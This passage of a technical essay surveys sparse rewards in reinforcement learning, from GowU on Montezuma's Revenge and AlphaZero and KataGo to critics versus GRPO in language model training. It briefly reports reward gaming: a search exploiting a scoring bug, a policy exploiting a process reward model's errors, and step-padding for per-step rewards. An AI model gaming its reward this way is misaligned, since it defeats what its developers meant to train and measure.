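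The strongest recent result comes from GowU, a method in *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (Mhammedi and Cohan, 2026) that uses saved states differently. It runs 128 copies of the game in four groups. Each copy mostly repeats one random action for a few steps. When a copy loses a life, it restarts from the state of the highest-scoring survivor in its group, with ties going to the one with the highest RND error. Occasionally, the whole group moves to the best state.

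GowU found routes worth 98,249 points on average within 400 million frames. When Mhammedi and Cohan chose survivors without using the RND error, GowU failed to finish even the first level. This suggests that the RND error was already a good measure of novelty, and that the weak point was training a policy to maximize it.

Policies trained on these routes scored 196,312. Each policy learned from ten separate searches, which together used up to 4 billion frames, and the training took another 15 to 20 billion. Finding the reward therefore took fewer frames than learning to collect it reliably.

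The table gives average scores under sticky actions. It includes MEME and BYOL-Hindsight, two strong novelty-seeking agents that Mhammedi and Cohan use for comparison.

| Agent | Score | Restores saved states in training |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, no bonus | 2,497 | No |
| RND | 8,152 | No |
| MEME | 9,429 | No |
| BYOL-Hindsight | about 14,500 | No |
| Go-Explore | 43,791 | Yes |
| GowU | 196,312 | Yes |
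| Go-Explore with knowledge of the game | 1,731,645 | Yes |

GowU's score also needs qualification. The search found a bug that awards points repeatedly, and the researchers had to write a filter to stop the search from exploiting it. Some of the best policies wait near the first room for its key to reappear instead of exploring the level.

Agents outside a simulator usually can't restore a saved state. Ecoffet and colleagues also built a version of Go-Explore that doesn't need to, because it learns a policy for returning to earlier states. But that policy has to be reliable, so the agent again has to learn a lot before it can explore well.

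### Guarantees for small environments

In environments with few enough states to list, an agent can learn near-optimal behaviour from an amount of experience that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Satinder Singh, who later co-wrote *Reward is enough*, proved this with Michael Kearns in 2002. Their algorithm, E³, explicitly chooses between exploring and using what the agent has learned. The limit of 230 steps for the lock is a simple case of the same idea.

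Later work asked how much a long wait for the reward adds to the cost. Zhang, Ji and Du (2021), in *Is Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Bandits?*, assume that the total reward in a run is at most 1, as it is when the only reward is for winning. They measure the agent's *regret*, the total reward it misses over $K$ runs compared with the best policy. For $S$ states and $A$ actions, their algorithm's regret is at most about

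$$\sqrt{SAK} + S^2A$$

leaving out constants and logarithms. The horizon appears only in the logarithms, so making the runs a thousand times longer barely changes the guarantee if the number of states stays the same. The first term is also about the least that any algorithm can achieve when every run lasts a single step. In a small environment, then, an agent that explores well loses very little because its reward comes late.

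It can even explore before it knows what the reward is. Jin, Krishnamurthy and colleagues proved this in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a result Mhammedi and Cohan summarise as showing that a phase of pure exploration can be enough for efficient planning afterwards. In the lock, the agent can try both actions in every position in 230 steps. It could then plan a route to a reward at any position without taking another step. In general, the number of runs needed grows with $S^2A$, so preparing for every possible reward takes more runs than learning about one, by a factor of roughly the number of states.

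This is the strongest theoretical support for the answer in *Reward is enough*. The reward can be extremely sparse without making the problem hard, provided the agent learns from its observations and seeks out what it hasn't seen. But the guarantee depends on $S$, so it is useless for Atari or chess, where the agent has to generalise.

### Good features are not enough

Even a suitable set of features may not solve this. Suppose the optimal value of every action is a weighted sum of $d$ features that the agent can observe, so it has to learn only the $d$ weights. In supervised learning this would be easy, because $d$ well-chosen examples of actions with their optimal values would determine the weights.

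A reinforcement learning agent never sees those examples. The return that follows an action equals the action's optimal value only if the agent acts optimally afterwards, which it doesn't yet know how to do. Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári (2021) proved in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Planning in MDPs With Linearly-Realizable Optimal Action-Value Functions* that, in the worst case, this difficulty makes the experience needed grow exponentially with the number of features or with the horizon, whichever gives the smaller result. This holds even if the agent can query a simulator.

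*An Exponential Lower Bound for Linearly-Realizable MDPs with Constant Suboptimality Gap* (Wang, Wang and Kakade, 2021) shows that agents that learn only by acting can still need an exponential amount of experience, even when the best action in every state beats the next best by a fixed margin. With a simulator that can start from any state, the same assumption makes efficient learning possible. Restoring saved states, which helped in Montezuma's Revenge, can therefore make an exponential difference in theory.

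These are worst cases, constructed to be hard. Silver and colleagues had already granted that such environments exist, and the proofs don't show that natural environments resemble them. But the proofs do show that learning can be inefficient even when the value function has a simple form, so any general argument for efficiency needs a further assumption about the environment.

### Why random exploration often works

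Many successful agents explore just by taking random actions, although in the worst case this requires an exponential amount of experience. *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) suggests that random exploration works because, in many environments, the best action is also the one that would work out best if the agent acted at random from then on.

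In the five-room corridor, for example, the coin-tossing agent's values rise towards the exit, so an agent that always moves to the higher-valued neighbouring room walks straight out without knowing the best policy's values.

Sometimes the agent has to look a few steps ahead before it assumes random play. Let $k$ be the number of steps over which it considers its actions carefully, including the present one, and let $\Delta_k$ be the smallest difference, in any state, between the resulting values of the best action and the next best. The total reward is scaled to lie between 0 and 1. If choosing by these values is always optimal, Laidlaw and colleagues define the *effective horizon* as

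$$\bar H = \min_k\big[\,k + \log_A(1/\Delta_k^2)\,\big]$$

where $A$ is the number of actions. The experience needed is exponential in $\bar H$ instead of in the full length of a run, and the exponential part works out as $A^{\bar H} = A^k/\Delta_k^2$.

In a game with 18 actions, $k = 1$ is enough if, in every state, playing randomly after the best move wins at least 20 percentage points more often than playing randomly after any other move. The exponential part is then $18/0.2^2 = 450$, however long the game lasts. By comparison, there are more than $10^{125}$ possible sequences of 100 actions.

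The lock has no such shortcut. If a wrong action ends the run, random play succeeds once in 524,288 runs after the right action in position 1, and never after the wrong one. Success rates under random play therefore rank the actions correctly, but the difference is too small to measure without a very large number of runs. The formula is smallest when the agent looks ahead all 20 steps, which gives $2^{20}$, or about a million, so the effective horizon is the full length of the lock.

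Laidlaw and colleagues tested the idea on 155 benchmark environments, to which they added sticky actions. In more than half of them, always choosing the action with the highest value under random play earned at least 95% of the best possible return. Many others needed only two to five steps of lookahead.

They also built an algorithm, SQIRL, that explores only at random. It trains a network to predict the returns of random play and then bootstraps for a few steps. SQIRL found an optimal policy in 85% of the environments where both PPO and DQN did, and in none where both failed. This suggests that the standard agents often succeed because the environment is easy, and that long chains of bootstrapping contribute less than one might expect. SQIRL still failed in some environments that PPO or DQN solved, so the effective horizon doesn't fully explain the agents' performance.

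The result may also reflect how researchers choose benchmarks. They can measure little in a game where random play never earns a reward, so popular games probably have shorter effective horizons than many real tasks. For the founder in Patel's example, random decisions would almost never lead to a payout, so comparing how often they did would require an impractically large number of companies.

A policy that starts out picking the right action 90% of the time opens the 20-position lock on about 12% of its attempts, compared with about one in a million for random play. This is why pretraining can substitute for a great deal of exploration.

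## How much experience game-playing agents have needed

An agent that learns a two-player game by playing itself doesn't have to search for its first reward, because one side wins every game that isn't drawn, however badly both play. Gerald Tesauro of IBM relied on this in TD-Gammon, a backgammon program from 1992. According to MIT's lecture notes *TD-Gammon*, the program's reward was +100 for a win, −100 for a loss and 0 in every other state, and it played 1.5 million games against itself. A neural network estimated the value of each position and learned by TD(λ).

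Tesauro reports in *TD-Gammon, a Self-Teaching Backgammon Program, Achieves Master-Level Play* that the program reached a strong intermediate level from a raw description of the board. It came close to the level of the world's best players only after he added hand-crafted features to the network's input. This fits Sutton's view that good generalisation has usually come from researchers. Sutton also told Patel that AlphaGo, DeepMind's first champion Go program, was in some sense "merely a scaling up" of TD-Gammon, with a new search method.

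The table compares TD-Gammon with later agents. KataGo is an open-source Go program. BBF ("Bigger, Better, Faster"), EfficientZero V2 and MeanQ-BBF learn each Atari game from about two hours of play.

| System | When reward arrives | Extra signals | Experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD-Gammon (1992) | End of the game | TD errors | 1.5 million games |
| DQN (2015) | When the score changes | TD errors, replay | 50 million steps per game, or 39 days of play |
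| AlphaZero, chess (2017) | End of the game | Search results | 44 million games |
| KataGo (2019) | End of the game | Search results, final ownership of the board, score, opponent's reply | 4.2 million games |
| BBF (2023) | When the score changes | TD errors, replay, prediction of future features | 100,000 steps per game |
| EfficientZero V2 (2024) | When the score changes | Learned environment model, search | 100,000 steps per game |
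| MeanQ-BBF (2026) | When the score changes | As BBF, averaged over five networks | 100,000 steps per game |

The agents reached different standards, so the last column isn't a ranking. The board-game programs played at close to the level of the best humans or well above it, whereas Atari researchers usually compare their agents with a tester who had practised for two hours.

### What AlphaZero learned from

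In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) trained AlphaZero separately for each game, starting from random play. It played 44 million games of chess in training, which would take a person playing ten games a day about 12,000 years. It then played 100 games against Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion, and lost none.

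The results of 44 million games carry at most about 70 million bits, or 9 megabytes, and only if wins, draws and losses are equally common. AlphaZero had a second source of training targets, which appears in its loss function:

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

Here $z$ is the result of the finished game and $v$ is the value network's prediction of it. The vector $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ gives the share of the search that went to each move, and $\mathbf{p}$ gives the policy's probabilities for the same moves. The last term keeps the network's weights small.

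The value network therefore learned from final outcomes. No term moves $v$ towards a later prediction, so Sutton misspoke when he told Patel that AlphaZero used TD.

Value predictions still train the policy, through the search. As in MuZero, AlphaZero's 800 simulations before each move use $v$ to evaluate positions several moves ahead, and the policy learns to match the search's choices. If a rook sacrifice leads to positions with high predicted values, the policy's target for that move goes up regardless of who wins the game. The improved policy then plays better games, and their results train the value network. So Sutton's general account of chess, in which a rise in the predicted chance of winning reinforces the move that caused it, is roughly right for AlphaZero's policy.

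The search also supplies far more targets than the game results do. AlphaZero trained on 700,000 batches of 4,096 positions, or about 2.9 billion positions, each with its own target from the search. That is about 65 search targets for every game of chess.

Training $v$ on real outcomes limits the damage from bad predictions. An error in $v$ can mislead the policy, but it never becomes the target for another value estimate, so it can't build up over thousands of bootstrapped updates as it did in Park and colleagues' combination lock. Errors also tend to cancel within a search, because AlphaZero averages its value estimates over many positions. Silver, Hubert and colleagues contrast this with traditional chess programs, which assume each side always plays its best move and so carry the largest errors back to the current position.

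### Self-play, rules, search and cheap simulation

Silver, Hubert and colleagues didn't remove AlphaZero's advantages one at a time, so one has to judge their separate contributions partly from other systems.

Unlike an agent alone in a maze, an agent in self-play gets a reward from its first decisive game, and its results stay informative because its opponent is equally strong.

The rules gave AlphaZero a perfect environment model, which it used to generate the positions in its search, recognise the end of a game and score it. MuZero later matched AlphaZero's play without being given the rules, so a learned model can replace them when the agent can play enough games.

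Because AlphaZero knew the rules and played against itself, it could in principle have simulated all 44 million games internally. In Dyna's terms, every game was imagined. The number of games therefore measures computation, since AlphaZero needed no experience of an unknown environment. This makes it weak evidence on sample efficiency in the complex, unknown environments that *Reward is enough* discusses. MuZero is better evidence because it had to learn the effects of its moves.

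Search seems to matter more for training the policy than for training the value network. Wu (2019) notes in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, which introduced KataGo, that the first AlphaGo could train a decent value network on games the policy played without search. Training the policy requires long searches, because a short search rarely departs far enough from the policy's move probabilities to correct them. If a chess game lasts 100 moves, counting both sides, AlphaZero's training involved about 3.5 trillion search simulations.

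Gathering this much experience was practical only because games could be simulated quickly, far faster than Patel's founder could start companies. AlphaZero finished its chess training in nine hours, with 5,000 of Google's TPU chips generating about 1,400 games per second.

### Getting more from each game

Wu thought AlphaZero's value network was short of data, with "only one noisy binary result per entire game". KataGo learns from the same kind of self-play but takes more information from the end of each game. In Go, the player who controls more of the board wins, after an adjustment for moving second. KataGo learns to predict who will own each of the 361 points, as well as the final margin. It also learns to predict the opponent's next move. According to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), these extra outputs are used only to speed up training, not to choose moves.

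Wu attributes the benefit to better credit assignment. Suppose KataGo loses a game because it misjudged one corner. The result alone doesn't identify which part of the board caused the loss. With ownership targets, the errors are large in that corner and small elsewhere, so the network should need fewer games to correct the mistake.

He tested each of KataGo's changes by leaving it out of a training run of about two days:

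| Left out | Rating after two days | Training needed to match that rating, relative to full KataGo |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1329 | 1.00 |
| Ownership and score targets | 1139 | 1.65 |
| Layers that summarise the whole board | 1153 | 1.60 |
| Go-specific inputs and shortcuts | 1168 | 1.55 |
| Varying the length of searches | 1242 | 1.37 |
| Predicting the opponent's reply | 1255 | 1.30 |
| Extra exploration in the search, filtered out of the policy targets | 1276 | 1.25 |

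The ownership and score targets made the biggest difference. The version without them was rated 190 points lower, which means it would win only about a quarter of its games against the full version. The comparison is approximate, but it is fairly direct evidence that getting only one bit per game limited the learner.

The benefit of these targets is much smaller than KataGo's total improvement. KataGo overtook ELF OpenGo, Facebook's replication of AlphaZero, with about a fiftieth of the computation. The factors in the table multiply to only 9.1, and Wu suspects longer runs would have shown larger effects.

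Somebody also had to know that the result of a Go game is a sum over points on the board. Wu suggests predicting the parts whenever an outcome is a sum or combination of smaller events. A founder could predict what each customer will buy, although most of what makes a company succeed is harder to divide up. Predicting the opponent's reply is easier to generalise, since any agent can try to predict what its environment will do next.

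KataGo's later networks trained for over 15,000 GPU-days, about 30 times as many as the original run. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* describes trained opponents that could exploit these networks' weaknesses, so even that much self-play left gaps in what the networks had learned.

### Atari in two hours

Ye and colleagues tested EfficientZero on the Atari 100k benchmark, which allows about two hours of play in each of 26 games. In *Bigger, Better, Faster*, Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2023) reached human level on the same benchmark with BBF, which has no environment model and no search. On the scale used for EfficientZero, where 1 is the human tester's level, BBF averaged above 1 over the middle half of all runs.

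BBF is a form of Q-learning with many changes:

- Its network has 15 layers, each four times as wide as in the original design.
- It makes eight updates per step. DQN made one update every four steps, so BBF makes 32 times as many from the same experience.
- After every 40,000 updates, it resets the last layers to random weights and moves the image layers halfway towards random ones.
- After each reset, it bootstraps over 10 steps at first and gradually shortens this to 3, while it raises the discount rate from 0.97 to 0.997. The long interval speeds up early learning, and the short one gives more accurate values later.
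- It learns to predict the features of future screens, using the loss from the SPR agent.
- It shrinks its weights slightly on each update, which discourages overfitting, and it uses a target network.

Schwarzer and colleagues removed parts of BBF's design to see which mattered. Removing the prediction of future features lowered scores substantially, and the resets were also important. Shrinking the weights helped more when BBF made more updates per step. The target network, which several earlier agents on this benchmark had left out, became critical once the network was large. When they enlarged the network of the agent on which they based BBF without making other changes, its performance collapsed.

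The prediction loss adds a signal from the observations, and most of the other changes let a large network keep learning from the same experience without the usual instability and loss of plasticity, but none of them gives the agent more reward.

Schwarzer and colleagues also tested BBF on 55 games with sticky actions, including 29 outside the benchmark. BBF roughly matched DQN, which had trained on 500 times as much data, or about 930 hours of play. Elsewhere, however, the paper compares BBF's two hours of play with 256 hours for DQN.

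Recent gains on the benchmark have been smaller and have required a lot of computation. Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, trained five BBF networks together and averaged their value estimates, which makes the bootstrapped targets less noisy. With two updates per step, this agent, MeanQ-BBF, scored 0.96, compared with 0.84 for a single BBF. It beat BBF on 15 of the 26 games and used about eight times the computation. Widening a single network to a similar total size lowered the score to 0.72 and took 14 times as much computation as BBF. MeanQ-BBF's score isn't a new record, because BBF had passed 1 with eight updates per step, a setting for which Feigenbaum and colleagues didn't have enough computation. *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025) lists EfficientZero V2, which searches with a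 learned model before every action, as the record holder.

Two hours of play is still not enough for some games. When *Bigger, Better, Faster* appeared, no agent had reached the tester's level on all 26 games without far more experience. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026) uses 200 million frames of training on each of ten challenging games, 500 times the benchmark's limit.

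### What counts as efficient

The human tester sets a fairly low standard. According to *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), human world records average about 1,230 times the tester's level on the same scale, although a few games with very high scores inflate that average. An agent at human level on Atari 100k has matched a beginner with two hours of practice. But the tester had decades of life experience before practicing, while BBF started with random weights.

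Patel makes a much larger comparison in his essay *The data black hole at the center of AI* (June 2026). He estimates that a person who hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour takes in roughly 200 million tokens by adulthood. The most capable language models train on tens to hundreds of trillions, and he calls the difference close to a million-fold. That is near the top of his range. For a model trained on 10 trillion tokens, the difference would be 50,000-fold.

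One objection Patel considers is that people also see, hear and touch things, which he thinks would bring their total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens. With 100 billion for the person and 100 trillion for the model, the gap shrinks to a thousandfold. He replies that blind and deaf people are just as intelligent with far less sensory data. This is a good reason to doubt that the volume of sensory data matters, but it doesn't show that people could do without all of it, because a blind child still learns from touch, sound and movement.

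Larger models also learn more from each token, and the brain has perhaps 100 trillion synapses, compared with Patel's guess of 5 trillion parameters for a leading model. He answers with a formula from *Chinchilla*, DeepMind's study of how a language model's error depends on its size and its data:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{B}{D^{0.28}}$$

Here $L$ is the model's error, $N$ is its number of parameters, $D$ is its number of training tokens, and $E$, $A$ and $B$ are constants. When a developer divides computation optimally between size and data, the size term is about 0.82 times the data term. An infinitely large model would have no size term, so the data term could grow to 1.82 times its old value without raising the error. The developer could then cut the data by a factor of $1.82^{1/0.28}$, or about 8.5, which Patel rounds to ten. The calculation is correct, but it applies the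 formula far beyond the range of models used to fit it and leaves out the gains from reusing data.

Another objection is that these models learn more than any person does, including many languages, most academic subjects and a great deal of trivia. Dividing their token count by a person's therefore compares different amounts of learning. Patel accepts that no human life is long enough for such broad training. He also points out that a company can spread the cost of training over billions of uses, so an inefficient learner may still be profitable.

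The most important objection for games is that evolution has already trained people. Patel answers that the genome is only about 3 gigabytes, of which 1–2% codes for proteins, while the parameters of a leading model take up terabytes. In his view, evolution probably found good settings and goals for learning, but each brain still has to learn for itself. He adds that an educated person can pick up a new programming language without a hundred professors, whereas a pretrained model still needs a huge number of examples for each new skill.

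### What people bring to a new game

Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, measured how much people depend on what they already know. They built a platform game where the player must fetch a key and reach a door while avoiding spikes and an enemy. The only reward came at the end, and the players weren't told the goal. The researchers then changed how the game looked or responded, without changing its layout or reward, and had a new group of 120 people play each version.

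| Version | Average time (minutes) | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 |
| Objects appear as plain blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Background hides which surfaces can hold the player | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Objects have misleading appearances, such as a ladder that looks like fire | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| As with the hidden surfaces, and no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
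| Plain blocks hidden among decoys | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All these visual cues hidden together | 20 | 40 |

Nearly everyone went to the key before the door in the original game, but only 42 of 120 did in the version with plain blocks. Hiding all the visual cues made people about 11 times slower, and their exploration became almost random. The true slowdown was probably larger, because many players gave up before finishing.

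Dubey and colleagues used a smaller game because the full one was too hard for their artificial agent. People finished the smaller game in about 3,000 inputs, or 6,500 when the researchers disguised its objects. Their agent, which received a curiosity bonus, took about 4 million inputs in both versions. It had no prior knowledge of objects such as ladders, so changing their appearance didn't slow it down.

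Hiding the familiar cues only narrowed the gap. Twenty minutes of play is roughly 60,000 inputs at the same rate, still far fewer than the agent needed on an easier game. Some of the remaining difference is due to the weakness of a 2018 agent, but the players also kept many other advantages, such as knowing that things fall, that the arrow keys move a character and that games have goals. When the researchers also reversed gravity and scrambled the controls, they themselves had great difficulty finishing the game, even after hundreds of attempts at an earlier version.

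The most general priors helped players most. Players lost more time when they couldn't tell objects from background, or when similar things looked different, than when they couldn't recognise a key. Infants seem to acquire this knowledge in about the same order, from general to specific. They have a basic notion of objects by two months, group things by similarity at three to five months, and recognise individual objects quickly only at 18 to 24 months. Evolution may well supply much of the earliest knowledge, although a two-month-old has already spent hundreds of hours looking around. People have to learn later what keys and ladders are for.

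Patel's point about the size of the genome is weaker against priors this simple. The assumption that similar-looking things behave alike takes very little space to store, and the design of an image-processing network already includes it. This is probably why hiding visual similarity was the only change that hurt the artificial agent, which then took nearly twice as long. A few inherited assumptions like this could save a learner a great deal of experience without containing anything like a trained network.

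These priors work much like a good initial value function. People expect a key to be useful before it has led to any reward, so a single reward at the end mostly confirms their guess. Such guesses can also be wrong. In another of Dubey and colleagues' games, 30 people saw a princess and walked straight to her, which ended the game, so they missed rewards hidden in the empty space around them. An agent that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward as they did.

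## Sparse rewards in the training of language models

A language model trained on trillions of tokens starts a task with even more prior knowledge than a person starting a new game, but its reward is extremely sparse. When developers train a model to reason, it writes thousands of tokens and then gets a reward of 1 for a pass or 0 for a fail. The state is the prompt plus everything written so far, each token is an action, and there is normally no discounting. The value of a state is therefore the probability that the model will succeed from there.

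### Two ways to grade a token

PPO, the actor-critic method from the Atari and Minecraft comparisons, was the standard choice for language models until 2025. Its critic is typically a copy of the language model with a new output layer that gives a single number. For each token, PPO maximises

$$\min\big(\rho_t \hat A_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\big)$$

where $\hat A_t$ is the token's advantage, computed from the critic by generalized advantage estimation. The ratio $\rho_t$ is the token's probability under the policy in training, divided by its probability under the policy that wrote it. The clipping removes any incentive to change that probability by more than a fraction $\epsilon$, often 0.2, before collecting new rollouts.

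GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, has no critic. It samples a group of rollouts for the same prompt and compares their rewards:

$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of rollout $i$, and $\bar r$ and $\sigma_r$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. If two rollouts out of eight pass, each passing rollout gets an advantage of +1.73 and each failing one gets −0.58. Some versions leave out the division by $\sigma_r$. Every token in a rollout gets the same advantage, whether it belongs to the decisive idea or to a false start.

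Suppose a model solves a certain problem 25% of the time. In one rollout it has a good idea, which raises its chance to 80%, then makes an algebra slip that lowers it to 10%, and then gives a wrong answer. With an accurate critic, and without dividing by $\sigma_r$, the methods assign credit as follows:

| Method | Good idea | Slip | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
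| Critic without bootstrapping (λ = 1) | −0.25 | −0.80 | −0.10 |
| Critic with one-step TD errors (λ = 0) | +0.55 | −0.70 | −0.10 |

In the second row, the critic is only a baseline. Each token's advantage is the final reward minus the value before that token, so the slip gets most of the blame, but the good idea still gets some. Only bootstrapping rewards the good idea in a rollout that failed. Over many rollouts, though, the idea leads to a pass 80% of the time, so its average credit is +0.55 under all three methods. Without bootstrapping, it takes more rollouts to estimate that average accurately.

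### Why critics fell out of use

DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, was trained with GRPO and reasoned about as well as the best models of the time. Most open-source developers then stopped using critics. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) reports that they did so to save memory (the critic is often as large as the model it evaluates), to simplify their code, and to avoid the critic's unreliable estimates.

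DeepSeek's report on R1 also describes two failed attempts to get more than one signal per rollout. The first was a *process reward model*, a separate model that scores each step of the reasoning. DeepSeek found it hard to define a step and to judge whether one is correct. Automatic labels were not good enough, and human labels would not scale. The policy also learns to exploit the reward model's mistakes during training. The second attempt was a tree search like AlphaZero's. A chess position has a few dozen legal moves, whereas a language model chooses each token from a vocabulary of around 100,000. DeepSeek limited how far each branch could spread, but this tended to trap the search in mediocre answers. DeepSeek also could not train a value model accurate enough to guide the search.

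A process reward is a bonus for progress, like the ones Sutton and Barto warn against in chess. A model that earns a point for every correct step can earn more by writing many trivial steps. *Bringing Value Models Back* (Shan, Zhong et al., 2026) points out that a critic used as a baseline doesn't have this problem, because it doesn't change the objective the policy is trained to maximise. Poor estimates from the critic make the updates noisier but don't change their average direction.

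That protection disappears when the policy's advantages bootstrap from the critic. With λ = 0.95, a common setting in older control tasks, the final reward has a weight of only 0.6% for a token written 100 tokens before the end, and about $10^{-223}$ for one written 10,000 tokens before the end. Almost all of the earlier token's credit comes from changes in the critic's predictions over the next few dozen tokens. If the critic consistently overrates a certain kind of argument, every rollout that uses the argument gets the same wrong credit, and collecting more rollouts won't help. Practitioners avoid heavy bootstrapping because of this bias.

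Language model developers may have avoided bootstrapping too completely. Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison (2026) say in *Le Critique* that the R1 report compares only λ = 0.95 and λ = 1 for long rollouts. They tried λ = 0.999888, which gives the final reward a weight of 40% for the first token of an 8,192-token answer. This worked significantly better than λ = 1 on a set of short reasoning puzzles, although they ran only two random seeds.

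Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and of Safe Superintelligence, argued for value functions in an interview with Patel in November 2025. He described a model that works on a problem for a thousand steps and concludes that its approach is unpromising. With a value function, training could use that conclusion to discourage the decision that led to the approach, long before there was an answer to grade. Patel raised DeepSeek's difficulty, that partial solutions may be too varied for a network to learn their values. Sutskever thought this showed too little faith in deep learning, and he expected value functions to come into use. He also said that anything that can be done with a value function can be done without one, only more slowly.

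### When a critic is worth its cost

GRPO works better than its crude credit assignment would suggest. Asadulaev, Ognev and colleagues (2026) offer a theoretical explanation in *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs*. When training adjusts the probability of a late token, the gradient also flows back through the network's attention layers to its internal representation of earlier tokens. They prove that in an idealised model with continuous actions, this backward signal equals the gradient of the value function on average. For real text, they bound the error by how uncertain the model is about each token. This shows how credit can travel back without a critic, but GRPO still multiplies every token's part of the signal by the same advantage, so it doesn't separate good ideas from mistakes within one rollout.

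Averaging is a simpler explanation, and Wei and colleagues tested it in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. They start from the size of the batch, the number of rollouts behind each update. A larger batch reduces noise but leaves bias unchanged. If an agreement of 1 means that an update points exactly in the direction that raises expected reward fastest, then for a batch of $B$ rollouts

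$$\text{expected agreement} \approx \frac{c}{\sqrt{1+\nu/B}}$$

where $c$ is the agreement with an unlimited number of rollouts, and $\nu$ measures the noise. Suppose GRPO has $c = 1$ and $\nu = 4{,}000$, while PPO with a biased critic has $c = 0.8$ and $\nu = 500$. With 256 rollouts, PPO's agreement is 0.47 and GRPO's is 0.25. With 65,536 rollouts, PPO is stuck at 0.80 and GRPO has reached 0.97. The lines cross at about 5,700 rollouts.

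They measured both quantities on two simulated control tasks, swinging up a pendulum and making a two-legged "half-cheetah" run, with a single reward at the end. The formula fitted well. At every checkpoint measured on the half-cheetah, PPO had a lower $c$ than GRPO, and in 66 of 90 comparisons it had less noise. When they lengthened the task from 5 actions to 200, GRPO's noise rose from 144 to 4,032 on the half-cheetah and from 13 to 533 on the pendulum. They also proved that, under certain assumptions, noise grows at most in proportion to the number of actions when the total reward is bounded.

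The training runs mostly followed this pattern. PPO generally led at small batch sizes, while GRPO led or tied at the largest sizes in 15 of 18 comparisons on the control tasks. The three exceptions were all on the half-cheetah, where PPO with light bootstrapping still led. On longer tasks, GRPO needed larger batches to overtake PPO. On the pendulum, it overtook heavily bootstrapped PPO at 4 rollouts per update when the task lasted 5 actions, at 256 when it lasted 25, and at 65,536 when it lasted 200.

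For language models, Wei and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, with answers of up to 4,096 tokens, and a 4-billion-parameter model to carry out tasks in a computer terminal. The terminal agent could take up to 64 turns and fill 65,536 tokens before hidden tests graded the result. They adjusted λ to the length of the rollout so that, for the first token of a long rollout, the final reward kept a weight of about 0.005% (heavy bootstrapping), 14% (light) or 51% (lightest). The table gives average scores on test benchmarks, in percent:

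| Task | Rollouts per update | GRPO | PPO, heavy | PPO, light | PPO, lightest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 4 | 40.3 | 42.4 | 43.0 | 41.5 |
| Mathematics | 16 | 43.3 | 44.7 | 45.2 | 44.3 |
| Mathematics | 64 | 44.9 | 45.9 | 45.7 | 45.8 |
| Mathematics | 256 | 46.5 | 46.0 | 47.3 | 47.2 |
| Mathematics | 1,024 | 48.3 | 46.3 | 48.1 | 47.9 |
| Mathematics | 4,096 | 48.1 | 46.9 | 48.2 | 48.1 |
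| Terminal | 128 | 29.1 | – | 33.8 | 32.0 |
| Terminal | 512 | 32.9 | – | 37.5 | 38.8 |
| Terminal | 2,048 | 38.9 | – | 39.1 | 38.5 |

In mathematics, the critic's advantage disappears by about 1,000 rollouts per update, and by then heavy bootstrapping hurts performance. On the terminal tasks, PPO leads by up to 5.9 points at 512 rollouts, and all three methods tie at 2,048. This largely fits Sutskever's concession, since GRPO reaches the same performance with more rollouts.

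The terminal results are less certain than they look. Wei and colleagues ran only one training seed per setting, so the error bars cover variation between evaluations but not between training runs. The two PPO versions also swap rank between 128 and 512 rollouts. GRPO used groups of 16 while PPO took one rollout per task, so at the smallest batch size each GRPO update covered only 8 tasks, compared with 128 for PPO. Wei and colleagues checked that a different group size would have changed GRPO's updates very little in mathematics and the control tasks, but they did not check this for the terminal agents.

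By their estimates, a critic saved computation only at smaller batch sizes. On the terminal tasks, PPO with 128 rollouts per update slightly outscored GRPO with 512, using 91 GPU-hours instead of 342. At 2,048 rollouts, GRPO matched PPO with 18–29% less computation. These figures exclude the roughly 50 GPU-hours spent pretraining the critic that all the PPO runs shared. A developer who needed a critic for just one run would use about 141 GPU-hours, still less than half of GRPO's 342. The estimates also exclude the resources needed to run the terminals, which grow with the number of rollouts, so including them would favour the critic at small batch sizes.

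### Making the critic more accurate

A critic might do better still if its predictions were more accurate, and they can be very poor. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TPPO*, cut a model's solutions off at nine points and had the model finish each truncated solution 128 times to measure how its chance of success changed. A standard PPO critic got the direction of these changes right 50.3% of the time at the start of training and 45.9% at the end, no better than chance. In one case, the model's chance of success fell by 99 percentage points when it wrongly claimed that an equation had only one solution, but the critic predicted a rise of 4 points.

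These results seem to support DeepSeek's concern about training value models. They also show why λ matters so much. At λ = 1, such a critic can still reduce noise by estimating how hard each problem is, but a policy that learned from one-step changes in the critic's estimates would be learning from an essentially random signal.

Their remedy changes the form of the critic's output. By Bayes' rule, each new token shifts the odds of success by a factor:

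$$\log\frac{V_{t+1}}{1-V_{t+1}} - \log\frac{V_t}{1-V_t} = \log\frac{\Pr(\text{token}\mid\text{success})}{\Pr(\text{token}\mid\text{failure})}$$

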